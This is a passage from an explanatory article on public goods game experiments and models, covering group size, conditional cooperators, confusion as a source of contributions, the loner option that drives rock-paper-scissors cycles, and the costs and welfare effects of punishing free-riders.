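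People contribute anyway. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, added groups of 40 and 100, and gave most participants course credit instead of cash. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, list the average share of tokens that people contributed:

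| Marginal return and year | 4 members | 10 members | 40 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3 (1988)** | 13% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| **0.75 (1988)** | 50% | 46% | Not tested | Not tested |
| **0.3 (1994)** | 18% | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| **0.75 (1994)** | 43% | 44% | 39% | 38% |

People in groups of four and ten contributed much more when the marginal return was higher. Groups of four with a marginal return of 0.75 and groups of ten with 0.3 both play with r = 3, but in a 1988 experiment the groups of four contributed 50% and the groups of ten 29%. This agrees with Olson's claim about large groups. When the marginal return was the same, however, larger groups contributed no less, and at 0.3 they tended to contribute more.

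In groups of 40 and 100, contributions differed little between marginal returns of 0.3 and 0.75. But in a 2012 experiment with much lower returns, groups of 60 contributed 11% at a return of 0.02 and 20% at 0.04. If all 60 contribute a token, each gets back 1.2 tokens at the lower return and 2.4 at the higher. Weimann and Brosig-Koch suggest that people in large groups respond to how obvious the advantage of mutual cooperation is.

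### Conditional cooperators and the decline over rounds

Contributions usually fall as the game continues. In a 1988 experiment by Andreoni, people who stayed in the same group of five gave an average of 24 of their 50 tokens in the first round and 6 in the tenth. The average for people who changed groups every round fell from 25 to 12. People in changing groups had less reason to give now in the hope of receiving later, so that strategy cannot explain why they gave more.

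Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, looked for the cause in individual differences. They put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens, with a marginal return of 0.4. Each student filled in a table with how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. The table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so a student could lose money by answering carelessly. The students played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

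Half of the students were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when others gave more. Most of them gave somewhat less than the others did, and only four students matched the others exactly at every level. Thirteen students, or 30%, gave nothing, however much the others gave. Another six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less.

Contributions in a group of such people can fall towards zero even if nobody changes their rule for giving. Suppose that three members give 10 tokens each in the first round and then match the average the other three members gave in the previous round, while the fourth gives nothing. Each of the three sees an average of 6.7 and gives that in the second round, then 4.4 in the third and 1.3 in the sixth. Fischbacher and colleagues add that conditional cooperators who give slightly less than the average speed up the decline.

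Larger groups are more likely to include a free-rider. If 30% of people never contribute, 49% of pairs have no free-rider, compared with 24% of groups of four and 6% of groups of eight. In an experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues with a marginal return of 0.75, people gave about 75% of their tokens in the first round whatever the group size, but contributions then fell faster in larger groups. At a return of 0.3, however, groups of eight gave more than groups of four (23% against 11%). Contributions at this lower return were low from the start, so they had less room to fall.

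### Kindness or confusion?

One explanation for these contributions is that people care about others or want to return a favour. The other is that they misunderstand the game and slowly learn that contributing loses them money. Average contributions cannot show which explanation is right, because giving would decline under both.

Several findings point to confusion. Palfrey and Prisbrey's *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* describes people who swing between extreme generosity and extreme selfishness. In a 1992 experiment by Saijo and Yamaguchi, the marginal return was 1.43 in some games, so every contributed token earned its owner a profit. People still contributed only about 40% of their tokens. Some of the giving at low returns may come from the same confusion.

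Experiments can separate the explanations by not telling participants that other people are involved. Burton-Chellew and West (2013) had some participants put coins into a "black box" that paid them by the formula of the public goods game. These participants contributed about as much as people in the ordinary game. People gave less when the researchers drew attention to how contributions benefited others.

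Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people fill in contribution tables for games with computers, which could not benefit from the money. The same types appeared, including conditional cooperators. People who understood the game less well gave more. Fischbacher and colleagues' students had all answered ten control questions correctly, but Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that correct answers to such questions do not guarantee understanding. Houser and Kurzban (2002) also used computer partners and attributed about half of all contributions to confusion.

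Colin Camerer replied to the 2013 experiment that other games, comparisons between cultures and brain studies all point to deliberate concern for others. The black-box comparison also has a weakness. People who know nothing about a box may try it out of curiosity, while people in a group may give out of kindness, and the two averages could be similar by coincidence. The games with computers are harder to dismiss, though some people may apply a habit of fairness to a computer.

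Other experiments suggest that many conditional cooperators understand what they are doing. When researchers changed the incentives so that matching benefited the group only at some levels of giving, most people who had matched one for one in the standard game now did so only at those levels. The effect of group size at a return of 0.3 is also evidence of concern for others, because a giver loses the same amount per token in any group but benefits more people in a large one. According to Kurzban et al. (2001), learning alone does not explain the decline either. Most likely, both motives and mistakes matter, and standard experiments overstate how generous people are.

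*What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* explains that pure altruism and warm glow do not predict conditional cooperation in a linear game, because a person with either motive would give the same amount whatever the others gave. Reciprocity, or a dislike of being exploited, fits the data better.

### The option to stay out

In the standard game, everyone has to take part. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, added *loners*, who refuse to play and receive a small, safe income, σ. This is more than the zero that defectors earn in a group of defectors, but less than the r − 1 that each cooperator earns in a group of cooperators. Anyone left without a partner also receives σ. The players don't need to remember past games, recognise each other or be related.

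From time to time, N randomly chosen individuals receive an invitation, and those who accept share the return on their contributions equally. If S of them accept, each unit contributed returns r/S to its contributor. With r = 3, contributing therefore brings a net gain in groups of two, breaks even in groups of three and loses money in larger groups.

When most of the population are loners, the groups that form are small, and r is then larger than the number of players. Defectors still earn more than cooperators in the same group, but cooperators earn more on average across groups, as in the Simpson's paradox of the two groups of ten. If z is the fraction of loners, the difference between the average payoffs is

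W_C − W_D = (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z) − 1 − (r − 1)z^(N−1).

With r = 3 and invitations to five people at a time, cooperators do better than defectors when loners make up more than about 46% of the population. Cooperators then spread, which makes joining attractive, and groups grow. In larger groups defectors do better, and they spread until joining is worse than staying out. Loners then take over and the cycle begins again, with each type losing to one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

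Over a full cycle with σ = 1, the population averages 27% cooperators, 27% defectors and 46% loners. Everyone earns an average of 1, the same as they would without the game, although full cooperation would give them 2. The option to leave therefore keeps cooperation from disappearing but does not make people better off. If r is 2 or less, contributing loses money even in a pair, and cooperation appears only in short bursts.

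Hauert and colleagues found that cycles also appear under several other rules for copying successful players. If players instead switch to the best reply to the current population, the swings shrink and the types settle into a stable mixture. On a grid where people play in groups of nine and tend to copy successful neighbours, cooperators survive a compulsory game only if r is above about 3.9. With loners and σ = 1, they survive whenever r is above 2, but at low r average payoffs fall below the safe income.

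Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) tested the cycle with students who could contribute, free-ride or stay out. The researchers manipulated the decisions the students saw so that one type seemed the most common. Students soon turned to staying out when defectors seemed most common, cooperated more when loners did, and defected more when cooperators did. Cooperation remained substantial on average. The experiment is strong evidence for the order of the cycle because it produced each step separately.

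This mechanism works only if people who stay out do not receive the good. It can work for a hunting party, where someone who declines to join goes without meat, but not for national defence, which nobody can opt out of.

### How large must a fine be?

Punishment changes the defector's payoff directly. A person who defects in the linear game gains c(1 − r/N) compared with contributing. Contributing becomes the better choice if

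expected fine > c(1 − r/N).

In the group of five with c = 1 and r = 3, the expected fine must exceed 0.4. If defectors go unpunished half the time, the fine itself must exceed 0.8. A higher marginal return lowers the necessary fine.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let people see one another's contributions after each round and pay to reduce others' earnings. The further a person's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished that person. In groups that stayed together, people came to contribute nearly everything they had, whereas without punishment contributions fell towards zero.

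People might still have punished for their own later gain, because members of a lasting group benefit when a free-rider starts contributing. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, nobody met the same person twice, so any benefit from punishing went to strangers. Even so, 84% of the 240 participants punished at least once. Confusion about how the group account works does not readily explain why people would pay to punish free-riders.

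In the 2002 game, each member of a group of four had 20 tokens, the marginal return was 0.4, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target. A person who kept everything gained 12 tokens compared with contributing everything, so the other three had to spend a total of just over 4 to make this unprofitable. The punishers and their target together lost about 16. An extra contribution of 20 tokens gives the group a net gain of only 12, so the group loses overall if punishment changes one person's behaviour for a single round, but gains if the change lasts two rounds. The group gains more if the threat of punishment is enough, because nobody then loses tokens to punishment.

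### When punishment makes groups better off

Contributions can therefore rise while earnings fall. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) studied when punishment raises earnings and when it lowers them. Most experiments change one feature at a time, which makes it hard to compare the features' effects or see how they combine. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. The study involved 7,100 people and 360 conditions, half with punishment and half without.

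They measured efficiency on a scale from 0, what a group earns if nobody contributes, to 1, what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave, which tested 40 new conditions 8 to 12 times each, efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference that could more easily be due to chance. These groups contributed a lot even without punishment, so it had less room to improve results than in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

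The averages hide large differences between settings. In the second wave, punishment reduced efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Communication was the best predictor of the result, about three times as important as any other feature. Groups that can talk may agree on what to contribute and whom to punish, and so punish less often. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could communicate. In a longer game, a free-rider who starts contributing after being punished has more rounds to make up for the cost of the punishment, but players without an agreed rule also have more rounds to punish one another.

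Some results are harder to explain. Starting everyone's tokens in the group account, so that people had to withdraw them to free-ride, made punishment more effective when they could withdraw any amount but less effective when they had to withdraw everything or nothing. The size of the fine relative to the punisher's cost hardly helped to predict efficiency. This is consistent with the condition for deterrence, because a bigger fine deters defectors more but also destroys more money when someone imposes it.

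Alsobay and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the first wave, and it explained 53% of the variation in efficiency in the second. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2%. None of the 553 forecasters, most of them non-experts, outperformed the model. Experts had long known many of the relevant features but not how they combine. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns of a large gap between these games and real settings such as vaccination.

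Retaliation is another obstacle. In a Japanese-language paper on the motives for punishment and counter-punishment, Kamei and Tabero (2025) found that punishment had a limited effect when its targets could strike back, whether individuals or teams made the decisions.

### Who punishes those who do not punish?

Punishment is itself a public good, because everyone benefits when a free-rider starts contributing, but only the punishers pay for it. People who contribute but don't punish are *second-order free-riders*, because they rely on others to punish.

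Suppose that in the group of five, each punisher contributes 1 and pays 0.3 to fine each defector 1. In a population of defectors, a lone punisher loses 0.4 on the contribution and 1.2 on fining the four others. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers spread if they start above 31% and die out if they start below that.

Even if punishment gets started, it may not last when some cooperators never punish. These cooperators earn more than punishers while any defectors remain. Once the defectors are gone, the two types earn the same, and chance can reduce the number of punishers. When fewer than 10% of the population punish, a defector expects fines of less than 0.4, so defectors can return.

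*Pool punishment* replaces individual fines with a fund, much as taxpayers finance a police force. Members pay before anyone knows who will defect, so second-order free-riders, who contribute to the good but not to the fund, can be identified even when nobody defects. However, they also save the fee in every round, even when there is nobody to fine. If the fee is 0.1, the fine must exceed 0.1 for them and 0.5 for people who contribute to neither. In a 2010 model by Sigmund and colleagues, pool punishers prevailed only when they also punished people who did not pay for punishment.

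Paying outsiders to punish relieves group members of the task, but it can create other incentives. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports nine experiments and concludes that third-party punishment undermines cooperation if the punishers profit from it.

Contributors can gain directly from excluding a defector. When four of five members contribute and all five share equally, each contributor earns 1.4. If they exclude the defector, each earns 2. Any one of them should therefore be willing to spend up to 0.6 on exclusion, even if the other three do nothing. They still face a volunteer's dilemma over who acts, but not a prisoner's dilemma. This gain requires a rivalrous good, such as food, where excluding someone leaves more for the rest. If each contribution gives every member 0.6 regardless of group size, as with a radio signal, the others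 gain from exclusion only if it deters future defection.

### Two recent models of punishment

Voluntary participation can allow punishment to start. After loners have replaced defectors, either ordinary cooperators or punishers can replace the loners. If ordinary cooperators do, defectors soon replace them and the cycle repeats. If punishers do, they resist defectors and persist until ordinary cooperators replace them by chance.

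Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, asked what happens if people who stay out still affect the good. Patients who use private clinics, for example, relieve crowding in public ones, while an expert who leaves a group takes knowledge away. Each non-participant in the model adds σ₂ to the common pot, or removes it if σ₂ is negative. With r = 3 and the fine and cost used above, the population spends these shares of its time in each state:

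| Safe income | Effect of each non-participant, σ₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 86% punishers |
| 1 | +1 | 88% punishers |
| 1 | −1 | 85% non-participants, 13% punishers |
| 0.5 | 0 | 86% punishers |
| 0.5 | +1 | Almost 100% defectors |

The last row shows how help from outsiders can backfire. If three of five people stay out and the other two defect, each defector gets 1.5 from the outsiders' help. This exceeds the safe income of 0.5, so defectors no longer lose to outsiders and the cycle stops. When helpful outsiders add 1 each, the safe income must be above about 0.6 for punishers to dominate. Song and colleagues also found that when the safe income is 1, helpful outsiders lower the r that punishers need from about 2 to 1.4, while harmful ones raise it to about 3.

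In the second model, by Wang and colleagues, everyone takes part, but r can depend on how many cooperators and punishers are in a group. As in their model without punishment, selection is weak, and only the returns in uniform groups affect which type is most common in the long run. If r is the same in all-cooperator and all-punisher groups, punishers are more common than cooperators whenever the fine exceeds the cost of imposing it. For groups of five in a population of 100 with r = 3, punishers are also more common than defectors if the fine exceeds the cost of imposing it by at least about 0.32.

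The ranking of cooperators and punishers can reverse if returns differ between all-cooperator and all-punisher groups. With a fine of 0.1 and a cost of 0.01, cooperators become more common than punishers if r is at least 0.32 higher in an all-cooperator group than in an all-punisher group. A higher return in all-punisher groups can make up for a high cost of punishing. Enforcement might raise returns, for instance by making joint work more reliable, or lower them by taking up time, and the model does not determine which is more common.

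Both models assume that mutations are so rare that the population almost never contains more than two types at once. This makes second-order free-riding easier to overcome, because cooperators who do not punish do better than punishers only while there are defectors to punish, which requires all three types. If new defectors appeared often, punishers would keep paying to fine them while other cooperators saved the cost. Exit and favourable returns can therefore help punishment become established, but they protect it less against second-order free-riders when people often try defecting.
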